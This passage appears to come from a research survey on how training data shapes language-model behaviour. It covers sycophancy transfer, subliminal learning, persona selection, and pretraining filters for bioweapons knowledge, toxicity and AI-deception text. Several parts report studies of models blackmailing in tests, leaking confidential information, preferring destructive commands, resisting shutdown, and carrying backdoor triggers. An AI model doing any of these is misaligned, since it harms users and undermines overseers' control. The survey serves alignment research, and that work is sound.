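Dropping the date prompts changes nothing because the remaining responses all push the model in the same direction, and their average is the same as before. Replacing them adds 734 counterexamples where they have the most effect. Random mixing gives a straight line, close to what the researchers observed for dates. For a behavior like this, the attributable fraction of the date prompts is zero when measured by deletion and 80 percent when measured by replacement. Replacement identifies the documents a developer should rewrite, but it overstates the harm the originals did.

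Blackmail had more than one possible source. Almost every group of Gemini's responses that the researchers added to Olmo's data increased it. Even the responses to 89 prompts that at least one of the models had refused did so, though they made up less than 1 percent of the mixture. The researchers think that Gemini often commits blackmail because it tends to role-play, and that a model trained on its responses acquires both tendencies together. The test also partly measures ability, since the finished Olmo model almost never noticed that it could blackmail anyone. But ability does not explain the difference between the Gemini models, because the one trained on Olmo's data noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the others and was the least likely to use it.

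The averaging model assumes that Gemini's responses about other subjects push the model toward doubting the date. It is harder to explain why they would. There are three main possibilities: the responses contain mild examples of the trait, they carry it in some form unrelated to their topic, or they bring out a persona that already has it.

### Mild examples that no reader would notice

A filter that removes flagrant examples leaves the mild ones, and if there are enough of them, the behavior survives. The best evidence that this happens in real training data comes from Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked Olmo 3 7B factual questions that it could answer, then objected to its correct answers ("That's wrong! Try again."). The model switched to a wrong answer 12 percent of the time before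 preference training and 32 percent of the time afterward.

Nothing in the 260,000 preference pairs seems to train the model to give in to users. Only 4 percent of them are conversations with more than one turn, and a search found only 11 of these in which a user corrects a fact. The model doesn't abandon a correct answer in any of those 11. The accepted responses agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones (5.9 percent compared with 6.4 percent). When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was usually the rejected one.

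The trait came from the models that had written the responses. In nearly half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the accepted response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model gives in 22.5 times as often when a user objects. If one model, C, writes all the accepted responses and another, R, writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels for a response y is

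**ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y))**

where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that each model would write y. Training toward this reward moves the new model toward whatever distinguishes C from R, possibly including habits that the training prompts never bring out. Blank and colleagues tested this by swapping the two writers. With the original labels on these pairs, the trained model gave in 35 percent of the time, and with the labels reversed, 0.6 percent. They also trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates of giving in accounted for 76 percent of the variation among the trained models.

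Here, Blank and colleagues used the same kind of probe that had worked on OLMo 2 to choose pairs to delete, but deleting up to 60,000 of them did not reduce the behavior. They conclude that the signal is spread over the whole dataset. The failed deletion is weak support for that conclusion, because they also found that 75,000 random pairs written by the two Qwen models produce the full effect. With so much redundancy, deleting 60,000 pairs might achieve little even if those pairs had a much stronger effect than the rest.

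A better test compares equal amounts of data. Blank and colleagues used a second method to select the 25,000 pairs that should teach sycophancy most strongly, and trained one model on those and another on a random 25,000. Under Olmo's own training settings, the two models gave in equally often. Under more aggressive settings, the selected pairs added less than 3 percentage points. The same method did find unusually strong pairs in an older dataset, so it is capable of working. Influence in the Qwen pairs therefore seems to be very even, as the mild-mass explanation requires. (Bhalla and colleagues found that this dataset had little effect on sycophancy in general, but giving in to objections is only one kind.)

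These pairs are an unusual case of mildly bad data. A careful reader could have seen that each manual in the earlier example was a little dismissive, but the researchers could not detect sycophancy in any single pair here. The trait shows up only in the difference between two writers over tens of thousands of pairs. A developer could still shift the distribution by choosing writers that give in about equally often. In the other main part of Olmo's preference data, GPT-4.1 picked the better response from a pool of 23 models, and training on that part alone produced less than half of the increase.

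The same mechanism might explain some of Olmo's other habits. Two models wrote the responses in its fine-tuning data, and their answers to coding problems could reflect a general style that includes presenting both sides. But when Blank and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the accepted responses alone, the effect was less than half as large, and Rosser and Lee's training had no rejected responses either.

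### Traits in data about something else

Subliminal learning is the purest case of a trait passing through unrelated data. A student model picks up a trait of its teacher, such as a fondness for cats, by training on number sequences the teacher generated. Cloud and colleagues, who described the effect in 2025, trained the student only on replies that contained nothing but numbers, so a content filter had nothing left to remove.

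Subliminal learning depends on the size of the add-on that holds the new training. In Nief and colleagues' experiments with a preference for wolves, the student mentioned a wolf in about 9 percent of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 21 percent with a small add-on (rank 8), 50 percent with a larger one (rank 32) and 10 percent with a very large one (rank 512). Rosser and Lee's add-on had rank 64, the rank at which preferences for eagles, owls and wolves passed most strongly from teacher to student. Their low-compute training run was therefore in a range where subliminal learning can occur.

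The effect Cloud and colleagues found still probably doesn't explain these results. They found it when teacher and student start from the same model, and the teachers behind Olmo's data belong to other families. Google DeepMind makes the same argument about its own experiment, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. Its students also did not simply copy their teachers, since they doubted the date less often and committed blackmail more often.

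Data can also carry a trait through choices that a filter doesn't examine. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 records of an AI agent at work, each a sequence of instructions, commands and results. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the records, which included harmful actions such as slowing down another program to free up the processor. Dixit then had Gemini delete every harmful action and trained a second model on what was left. A third model was trained on records of the same tasks that Gemini had written to be harmless from the start. The test measured how often each model leaked confidential information in an unrelated scenario.

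| Training data | Leaks |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6 percent |
| A public dataset of tool use | 7.3 percent |
| Records written as harmless | 15.5 percent |
| Harmful records with the harmful actions deleted | 24.6 percent |
| Harmful records, unfiltered | 24.9 percent |

The harmful actions account for 0.3 points of the 20.3-percentage-point increase in leaking. The filtered records and those that Gemini wrote as harmless differ by about 9 points. Something in the remaining steps must cause this difference, perhaps their order or the choice of commands, but Dixit does not know which. Even the harmless records raised the leaking rate well above that of the public dataset, and the rate was 11.0 percent when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote them. Leaking therefore depends more on who wrote the data and with what instructions than on any action that a filter could find. However, Dixit measured leaking with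 a single prompt, and none of the models schemed in separate tests, so the effect may be narrow.

A related experiment shows how noisy such results can be. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes student models that learn a preference for destructive commands from records screened to exclude them. A language model checked 1,200 of these records and found only one that the screening had missed. Deleting it did not weaken the preference. In one of the three training runs, the student's rate of destructive choices rose from 8.8 to 27.8 percent after the deletion. Removing one record among 1,200 is unlikely to have caused that, so the change is probably chance. Researchers who ran each condition only once could easily have mistaken it for an effect of filtering.

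### A persona from before fine-tuning

According to the persona account, we can predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that response to that prompt. Training makes the assistant more like that character, even in respects unrelated to the example. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) in which models trained to use archaic bird names began to answer as if they lived in the 19th century, for instance by stating that the United States has 38 states. A list of bird names contains no mild errors about the number of states. The archaic names and the outdated count go together only because the same sort of person would produce both.

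They also cite inoculation prompting. Fine-tuning on insecure code makes a model broadly misaligned, but training on the same responses no longer has this effect if the prompts explicitly request insecure code. Under the persona account, the wording of the request matters a great deal because someone who writes insecure code on request is merely following instructions. If the harm lay in the code itself, the wording should make no difference.

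Fine-tuning can select a persona only if the model has already learned it, and there is some evidence that models learn personas early in pretraining. *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Pushing the activity in one of these directions brings out the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) looked for such directions in 17 copies of Olmo 3 7B saved during pretraining, and found the earliest within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining. Directions from early copies brought out the same traits in the finished assistant, although the directions kept changing as pretraining continued. The direction for malice was nearly complete by 12 billion tokens, while the one for humor had barely emerged by the end of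 pretraining. These results show that Olmo could represent a malicious or sycophantic character long before fine-tuning, but they don't show that fine-tuning works by selecting one.

Rosser and Lee tested more directly whether the seven habits were present before fine-tuning. The midtrained model often wanders off the task, so they began its written reasoning with "Okay," to make it respond more like an assistant. For some habits, that one word closed the whole gap between the midtrained and the fine-tuned model. A gap remained for using bold type, validating feelings and refusing. In another test, they cut off responses by the fully fine-tuned Olmo 3 just before a habit appeared and had both models continue from there. Most of the habits were also in the midtrained model, but validating feelings and refusing were not.

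Fine-tuning therefore seems to have taught the model to refuse, a habit that filtering could reduce. But fine-tuning mostly just brought out the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides, which filtering could not reduce. This fits the persona account well. Validation of feelings fits less well, because fine-tuning apparently taught it, yet deleting the relevant examples had no effect. The cause may be mild examples that the four methods missed, or the similar material in midtraining.

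A calculation shows why selecting a persona would make deletion useless. Suppose that the model is, in effect, weighing two characters who might be speaking, and that response i is r_i times as likely to come from the first as from the second. By the ordinary rule for updating probabilities,

**odds after training = odds before training × r_1 × r_2 × ... × r_n**

Suppose the first character is a brilliant programmer who despises beginners, the second is a patient teacher, and the initial odds are 1,000 to 1 against the programmer. If each of 5,000 coding answers is 1 percent more likely to come from the programmer than from the teacher, training makes the programmer almost certain. Deleting a quarter of the answers still leaves odds of more than a trillion to one in the programmer's favor. But if a developer keeps the full set and replaces ten answers with ones that are 100 times as likely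 to come from the teacher, the odds become about 27 to 1 in the teacher's favor.

Under the formula, the odds would jump from one character to the other at some point as the mixture changed, but Gemini's confusion about dates rose smoothly. Google DeepMind regards the smooth rise as mild evidence for something like the persona account, since it suggests a continuous underlying cause. It is at least as good evidence that many mild examples cause the confusion, since their effects would also add up smoothly. The team also doubts that Gemini has a single persona, because its three faults responded so differently to changes in the data.

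### Why this is not a case of the mild mass

The persona account and the mild-mass explanation both predict that deleting the worst documents won't remove the behavior, but they differ about what the remaining documents contain. Under the mild-mass explanation, each document carries a little of the trait, so making all of them slightly better would weaken it. Under the persona account, the fine-tuning documents may contain none of the trait. The programmer's 5,000 answers could be perfectly polite, or contain only code, and the model would still treat beginners with contempt because it had learned from other text that people who write such code tend to despise beginners.

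Rose's population strategy does not apply in that case, because it works by lowering everyone's exposure a little, and the exposure is already zero. A developer who rewrote every coding answer to be kinder to beginners might succeed, but only because kindness is evidence for a different character, and a few such answers might work as well as thousands.

The contempt would instead have two causes at different stages of training. Pretraining would have linked expertise with contempt, and fine-tuning would have selected a character with both traits. Someone who varied only the fine-tuning data would attribute the contempt to the coding answers, while someone who varied only the pretraining data would attribute it to the text that linked the two traits. Both would be right about their own comparison. The question of whether extreme or mildly bad data is responsible then applies to the pretraining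 text, where the link could come from a few thousand vicious forum threads or from millions of slightly impatient ones.

It can be hard to tell whether a document contains none of a trait or very little of it. Draganov and colleagues found that a preference for a subject such as Catholicism survives the removal of every document that seems to express it. In the discussion of Rosser and Lee's study, one of those researchers suggested that the documents bring out a persona through features scattered across the text in ways that nobody can interpret. A researcher who worked on the study suspected instead that an expert on Catholicism would notice a slight bias in every document. If so, the documents are a mass of mildly biased data that the filters were too crude to detect. The models trained only on code are harder to explain this way, because every coding problem would have to lean slightly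 to the left.

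## Does filtering pretraining text change conduct or only knowledge?

If fine-tuning mostly selects a character the model learned earlier, a developer who wants to prevent contempt for beginners may have to change the pretraining text. Most experiments of this kind filter out either a dangerous subject or toxic language, and the two kinds of filtering have had quite different results.

### Removing a dangerous subject

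In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning about biological threats. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each and filtered the text for some of them. Their strongest filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialized words. This removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of those in a shorter final training stage. They repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models so that all the models trained on the same amount.

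The researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions about related but fairly harmless biology. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of these right, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. So they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in other subjects didn't noticeably fall. This partly makes up for the lack of a control in which text was removed at random, since a general loss of data would presumably have lowered those scores too.

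The filtered models were also slow to learn the subject from later training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of text about it, for up to 10,000 steps. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, disrupts a finished model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles soon undid circuit breaking, but the filtered models still lacked the knowledge after the same training. This suggests that circuit breaking had only hidden the knowledge, whereas the filtered models had never acquired it. But *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes that missing information alone explains the slow learning, because rescaling a model's weights can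 also slow learning without changing what the model does.

Filtering removed facts but not the ability to use them. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a model that can search the web could find much of what the filter removed.

O'Brien and colleagues also added false documents about the subject to the final stage of training, expecting the errors to reduce the models' knowledge further. The false documents gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false text exposed the models to enough biology to improve their guesses on the test.

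Anthropic tested a similar filter on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and the other on unfiltered text. They drew the filtered text from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of documents. Filtering lowered accuracy on questions about the dangerous subjects from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Random guessing would get 25 percent, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

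**(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33 percent**

This calculation has the same form as the attributable fraction defined earlier, with random guessing as the baseline B0. The deleted documents accounted for a third of the measured knowledge, and the model's other abilities didn't significantly decline. The other two thirds must have come from text that the filter kept. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* had a larger effect, perhaps because its developers deliberately removed too much rather than too little. However, the two projects also used different models and tests.

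Chen and colleagues compared six ways of identifying harmful documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of what to flag, was the most accurate on artificial test documents. But when they used it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data had slightly more dangerous knowledge, possibly because real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents. As with fine-tuning data, the method that seemed best at recognizing harmful documents was not the best at choosing which ones to delete.

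### Removing words instead of documents

A few sentences on an unwanted subject can appear in a document about something else. GPT-2, which was trained on English web pages, learned some French from phrases quoted in them. A filter that works on whole documents must either leave such passages in or delete a lot of harmless text with them.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, which is closely related. A small classifier marked the medical tokens, and the researchers either left those tokens visible but didn't train the model to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering reduced knowledge of biology less than deleting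 documents did.

In models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering became more effective as model size increased. At the largest size, replacing tokens left a model as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute, compared with about 30 times less for document filtering. The filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

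Their results on relearning are less encouraging for document filtering than those of O'Brien and colleagues. They fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical text until each predicted it as well as an unfiltered model did. A model that had learned medicine and then unlearned it needed the least text. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much, while the token-replacement model needed 13 times as much. Larger models also needed less fine-tuning to recover, relative to their pretraining compute, with every method.

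### Removing toxic text

Developers began filtering out toxic language long before they worried about weapons. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran an early systematic test of this practice in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They scored documents with Perspective, a classifier that rates text from 0 to 1 for insults, profanity, threats and similar content. They deleted every document above a chosen score, pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the rest, and measured how often the models continued a prompt with toxic text. The table shows their results for C4, a collection of web pages.

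| Documents removed | Share of data removed | Change in toxic output | Change in ability to recognize toxic text | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 2.3 percent | 0 | −0.7 percent | +0.2 percent |
| Score above 0.9 | 5.1 percent | −9.0 percent | −0.9 percent | −0.7 percent |
| Score above 0.7 | 14.2 percent | −23.8 percent | −1.6 percent | −1.2 percent |
| Score above 0.5 | 24.2 percent | −35.0 percent | −1.8 percent | −2.0 percent |
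| Score above 0.3 | 39.2 percent | −52.1 percent | −5.2 percent | −2.7 percent |

Deleting the most toxic 2.3 percent of the data made no difference to the model's output. Deleting the worst 5.1 percent lowered toxic output by 9 percent, which is 1.8 times its share of the data. In OLMo 2's preference data, the worst 8 percent had about eight times the effect expected from its share.

Mildly toxic documents had a large combined effect. Those scoring between 0.3 and 0.5, which the classifier rated as probably harmless, made up 15 percent of the data. Deleting them after all the higher-scoring documents lowered toxic output by another 17 percentage points, almost twice as much as deleting all the documents above 0.9. Rose's table of mothers' ages shows the same pattern, with more of the cases in the large group at low risk. However, the order of removal may affect the comparison, because Longpre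 and colleagues always deleted the worst documents first.

Having less data does not by itself explain the fall in toxic output, because toxic output rose by 15.6 percent when the researchers instead deleted the least toxic 7.8 percent of C4. Those documents therefore had a negative attributable fraction, and deleting them raised toxic output by more than deleting the most toxic 5.1 percent lowered it. The curve for a second dataset, the Pile, was similar but flattened sooner. Deleting 2.6 percent of the Pile lowered toxic output by 9.2 percent, and deleting 39.9 percent lowered it by 31.1 percent.

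Toxicity is also a poor guide to whether a document is worth keeping. In both collections, documents with high toxicity scores tended to have higher quality scores. Books explain part of this, since they are well written but often contain profanity and sex. Removing the Pile's books, about 7 percent of the data, lowered toxic output by 6.2 percent and question-answering performance by 2.7 percent.

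### When toxic text helped

Longpre and colleagues tested models straight after pretraining, but the public mostly uses models that have had further training. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined whether some toxic text in pretraining might make that further training work better. The researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B on a fixed amount of C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, until the posts made up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 percent of the data. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic, including steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text.

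| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity score with no 4chan text | Toxicity score with 10 percent 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The toxicity scores run from 0 to 100 and come from a set of prompts about minority groups. Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained without it, as expected. After every treatment it was less toxic, by under 2 points for supervised fine-tuning and by more than 11 for preference training.

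The benefit was greatest when 4chan supplied about 10 percent of the text. Above that, steered models became more toxic again but stayed less toxic than steered models trained only on C4. Preference training worked best at 10 or 15 percent, depending on the test, and less well at 20 percent. Li and colleagues tested 25 percent only to make sure they had passed the best amount, and they advise against using that much.

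Some of the gains are smaller than they look. Strong steering damaged general text prediction more in the 4chan model than in the other model. At roughly equal damage, the scores were 8.2 with 4chan and 19.8 without, which is still a large difference. Li and colleagues also added text to harmful requests to try to make the models comply. Under strong steering, the 4chan model complied with 38.5 percent of 200 requests and the other model with 46 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

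Li and colleagues explain the benefit by how a model stores concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has separate directions in its internal activity, so some concepts overlap. The team trained a tiny model on artificial sequences and found that rare kinds of sequence overlapped more with others, and that adding examples of the rare kinds reduced the overlap. If toxicity is rare in the training text, a model's representation of it may overlap with harmless concepts, so suppressing toxicity also damages those concepts. In line with this, simple classifiers could detect toxicity slightly more accurately from the internal activity of the model trained on 25 percent 4chan text.

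The effect of these documents therefore depends on what happens after pretraining. Removing the 4chan posts from the 10 percent mixture lowers the untreated model's toxicity by 16 percent but raises the preference-trained model's by 42 percent. A developer who tested the model only right after pretraining would keep the filter, even though it made the finished assistant more toxic.

### Few documents for knowledge, many for conduct

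O'Brien and colleagues noticed that filtering worked better in their biology experiments than it had for toxicity. They also tested models from the Safety Pretraining project and found that those trained on text filtered for harmful content didn't consistently resist later fine-tuning better than those trained on unfiltered text. They speculate that filtering can remove precise scientific knowledge because it comes from only a small subset of documents. In their view, toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests doesn't require precise knowledge, so a model can acquire such a disposition from many kinds of text. Some exposure to harmful behavior may also help a model learn to avoid it.

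The results for C4 fit this hypothesis fairly well. Toxic output fell gradually as Longpre and colleagues removed milder and milder documents, whereas it should have dropped suddenly if a few documents were responsible. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8.4 percent of pretraining documents and nearly all the measurable knowledge on the stricter test, so the share of knowledge it removed was about 12 times the share of documents. In C4, the percentage reduction in toxic output was never more than twice the percentage of documents removed. But Longpre's most aggressive filter did halve toxic output, so filtering pretraining text can affect conduct too.

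Li's experiment also supports the hypothesis. The model that had read no 4chan posts still had a toxicity score of 41.4, and making a tenth of its training text abusive raised this by only 8 points. Most of its toxicity must therefore have come from web pages that Li and colleagues chose because they were almost free of toxic text. (Many of the test prompts are themselves toxic and invite a toxic continuation, so a high score partly reflects a model's tendency to continue in the same style.)

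How broad a behavior or ability is may predict the number of its sources better than whether we call it conduct or knowledge. Some narrow conduct came largely from a small part of the training data, such as OLMo 2's compliance with harmful requests that had a word limit and the gibberish that models wrote after a trigger phrase. Knowledge can also come from many sources, like the arithmetic that Ruis and colleagues traced to many demonstrations of a method. A fact about one virus has few sources, while general skill in biology and a general tone of voice each have many.

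The contrast may also depend partly on how easy the documents are to find. Specialized subjects have specialized vocabulary, so a list of words can identify most of the relevant text. Contempt for beginners is harder to find this way because phrases like "obviously" and "just read the manual" also appear in friendly replies. A filter that misses most of the contemptuous replies will have little effect, even if there are few of them. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to remove a subject and a disposition from the same text with equally accurate filters, and these experiments don't do that.

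Rathi and Radford's results on refusals show another difference between a subject and a tone. They trained their models to refuse medical questions while answering others. The model whose medical tokens they had replaced learned this better than the unfiltered model and refused medical questions about twice as often. They think the task was easy because the model only had to distinguish words it had trained on from words it hadn't. A model can't recognize toxicity that way, since toxic sentences use words that also appear in harmless ones. The method of filtering also mattered, since the model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

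### Inferring what the filter left out

A capable model might work out the missing knowledge from the text that remains. Scientists discovered the dangerous facts by reasoning from other facts and running experiments, so a filter that keeps general biology also keeps facts from which a model could start. On this view, filtering should become less effective as models improve, and a reliable filter would have to delete so much science that the model became far less useful.

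In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. But their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters and could barely hold a conversation about medicine, let alone work out medical knowledge missing from its training data. The trend could reverse in models that can do research. The models in *Deep Ignorance* used dangerous information when someone supplied it, and a model with a search engine or enough reasoning ability could obtain that information itself. Filtering would still help against people who use a weaker model without search.

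The objection applies even more strongly to conduct. One wrong inference about a laboratory procedure can make the result useless, but a model can be contemptuous without getting such details right. A model that had never seen a contemptuous reply could learn what one looks like from novels, advice columns and complaints about rude experts, none of which a filter for abusive text would remove. Influence scores suggest that models do learn from indirect sources like these, including the science fiction scene behind one model's refusal to be shut down.

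Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out research papers that describe how an AI system could deceive its developers, which might make models less able and less inclined to do so. If O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis is right, the filter should reduce ability more than inclination, because a detailed strategy may appear in only a few papers, while the general idea of a deceptive machine is common in popular fiction.

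### Whether large models need filters at all

Developers also filter pretraining text for quality, and much more aggressively than for danger or toxicity. One standard pipeline discards about 98 percent of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that with enough computing power, a model does best with no filter.

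Researchers took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1 and 50.4 percent of it. They trained models of several sizes on the sample and on each filtered version, passing over the data many times. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best when trained on the unfiltered text, and larger models reached that point sooner.

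Mohri and colleagues then added junk documents to the training data. Documents made of random letters did little lasting harm to the larger models. Real documents with their words in random order even helped, presumably because a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris". But the compute needed for unfiltered data to beat filtered data grows quickly with the amount of text. For their 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl, they predict that training on everything would beat training on a standard filtered version at about 10^30 operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs so far.

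The study measured only general ability, so it doesn't show that bad documents don't matter to large models. Its main test was how well a model predicts ordinary web pages, educational text and artificial textbooks, supplemented by standard question-answering benchmarks. A model trained on abusive pages may do very well on these tests and still insult people. The models had no training as assistants, and nobody tested whether they were abusive or would help with crimes.

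Filtering can improve a model's abilities while worsening its conduct. When Longpre and colleagues filtered C4 for quality instead of toxicity, question answering generally improved, but toxic output rose by 7 to 11 percent. Deleting the highest-quality documents also raised toxic output by 9.7 percent, so a document's quality is a poor predictor of its effect on toxicity.

Mohri and colleagues' explanation for their result also suggests why it may not extend to conduct. They think a large enough model can handle good and bad text in separate parts of its network, so learning one doesn't interfere with the other. They prove this for a simple mathematical model in which the input always shows which kind of text it belongs to. In real text, the opening of a document usually shows this, and a model that recognizes a scrambled page can treat it differently from a normal one. But when a model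 predicts the first word of a document, it has no earlier text to use as a clue. On predictions of that word alone, the model trained with scrambled documents lost its advantage, and the researchers don't expect larger models to regain it.

A beginner's question to a chatbot may be more like that first word, since either a patient or a contemptuous reply can follow it and the question doesn't show which kind of page it belongs to. A larger model may be better at telling the two kinds of page apart and still have to pick one when the question fits both. Later training can settle which reply the model gives, but before then the pretraining text determines which one it tends to give.

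Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that data do lasting harm when they give the wrong answer in a context where the model needs the right one. A model trained on enough text that gives Copenhagen as the capital of France will learn that error. They argue that such errors are too rare in Common Crawl to matter much. In a small check covering four academic subjects, they found at least ten times as many pages supporting the correct answer to a test question as contradicting it. Even if correct facts greatly outnumber errors across the web, patient replies to beginners may not greatly outnumber impatient ones.

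## Does changing the whole mixture do more than removing its worst part?

If impatient replies to beginners are common across the web, deleting the worst of them still leaves many in the training data. A developer could instead add patient replies, rewrite the impatient ones, or label them so that the model learns to distinguish them from patient ones. Several teams have tried these methods on other kinds of bad behavior, and a few have compared them with filtering.

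### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

*Alignment Pretraining*, which studies the effect of text about AI, comes closest to a direct comparison. Novels, news stories and research papers often describe AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down, and a model that is told it is an AI might imitate them. To test this, the researchers compared 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data.

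The researchers trained one model on the original text. For another, they used a word filter to remove 9.3 percent of the pretraining data and 7.9 percent of the midtraining data, then repeated some of the remaining text to replace what was removed. For two more, they kept all the original text and added about 1 percent of artificial documents, or 5.5 billion tokens. These were articles, lectures and stories about an AI facing a high-stakes choice. The AI behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

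The test had 4,174 questions, each offering a good action and a bad one. One was whether the model would make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The artificial documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

| Training text | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, textbook questions | Bad choices after post-training, questions with matching documents |
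|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 percent | 40 percent | 34 percent |
| Filtered | 31 percent | 22 percent | 28 percent |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about bad AI | 51 percent | 40 percent | 21 percent |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about good AI | 9 percent | 6 percent | 9 percent |
| Filtered, plus documents about good AI | 4 percent | 4 percent | 7 percent |

(Post-training here means supervised fine-tuning and preference training. For the last column, the prompt also told the model that it was helpful, honest and harmless.)

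Before post-training, filtering lowered the rate of bad choices by 14 percentage points, and adding good documents lowered it by 36. Doing both was only slightly better than adding good documents alone. The good documents also lowered the rate on the textbook questions, so the model had not just memorized the right answers. When the researchers added only 500 million tokens of good documents, at the very end of pretraining, the rate after post-training was again 9 percent.

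The comparison is weaker evidence for adding documents than it appears, because the filter removed most discussion of AI, good and bad, instead of only the worst text. It deleted any document that contained a term such as "RLHF" or "transformer", and any that mentioned an intelligent machine and also used a negative word like "dangerous". Deleting only the stories about malicious AI might have worked better or worse.

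The added documents also resembled the test much more closely than the average deleted one did. When the researchers instead added fiction with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, the model improved far less. They suspect that stories contain too much plot and scenery, or that a small model cannot apply a story's example to a high-stakes decision.

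Surprisingly, the table shows that the model trained on extra documents about bad AI made bad choices 21 percent of the time after post-training, less often than the unfiltered model. This improvement was about half as large as the one from good documents, so perhaps half of the benefit of good documents comes from training on more text about the subject, regardless of how the AI in it behaves. But adding the bad documents only late in training raised the rate after post-training to about 42 percent. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

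Adding good documents throughout training also lowered the average score on seven ability tests from 49 to 45 percent, and the score on a test of physical common sense from 66 to 55 percent. Adding them late lowered the average by about 2 points. The good documents did not protect against emergent misalignment. All four main models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports.

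### How far the effect reaches

The same documents had a much smaller effect in a larger test, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 of the good documents and another on 230,000 of the bad ones, about 340 million tokens per set. It then trained both copies, and a third trained on neither set, to reason about mathematics and code. It left out safety training, which might have hidden the effect.

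On the questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the three models ranked as expected, but the differences were smaller. On most tests of ordinary conversation, the model trained on good documents and the one trained on bad documents scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third model. On tests of AI agents, the three did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make misbehavior more salient to a model, so later training corrects it more easily. That would also explain the 21 percent. OpenAI also says that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

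A document's content may matter more when it explains a developer's rules than when it tells a story. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discuss a written specification of how the model should behave. Two models with identical fine-tuning then adopted different values, depending on which specification their documents discussed.

But a little contrary data can undo such training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a shipping business in which an AI assigns crews to voyages, either by a charter of fairness rules or by price. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about AI dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheaper crew. When the charter and the price later conflicted, the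 model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2 percent) with ones that chose the cheaper crew over the charter's choice, the model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, though it still endorsed the charter in conversation.

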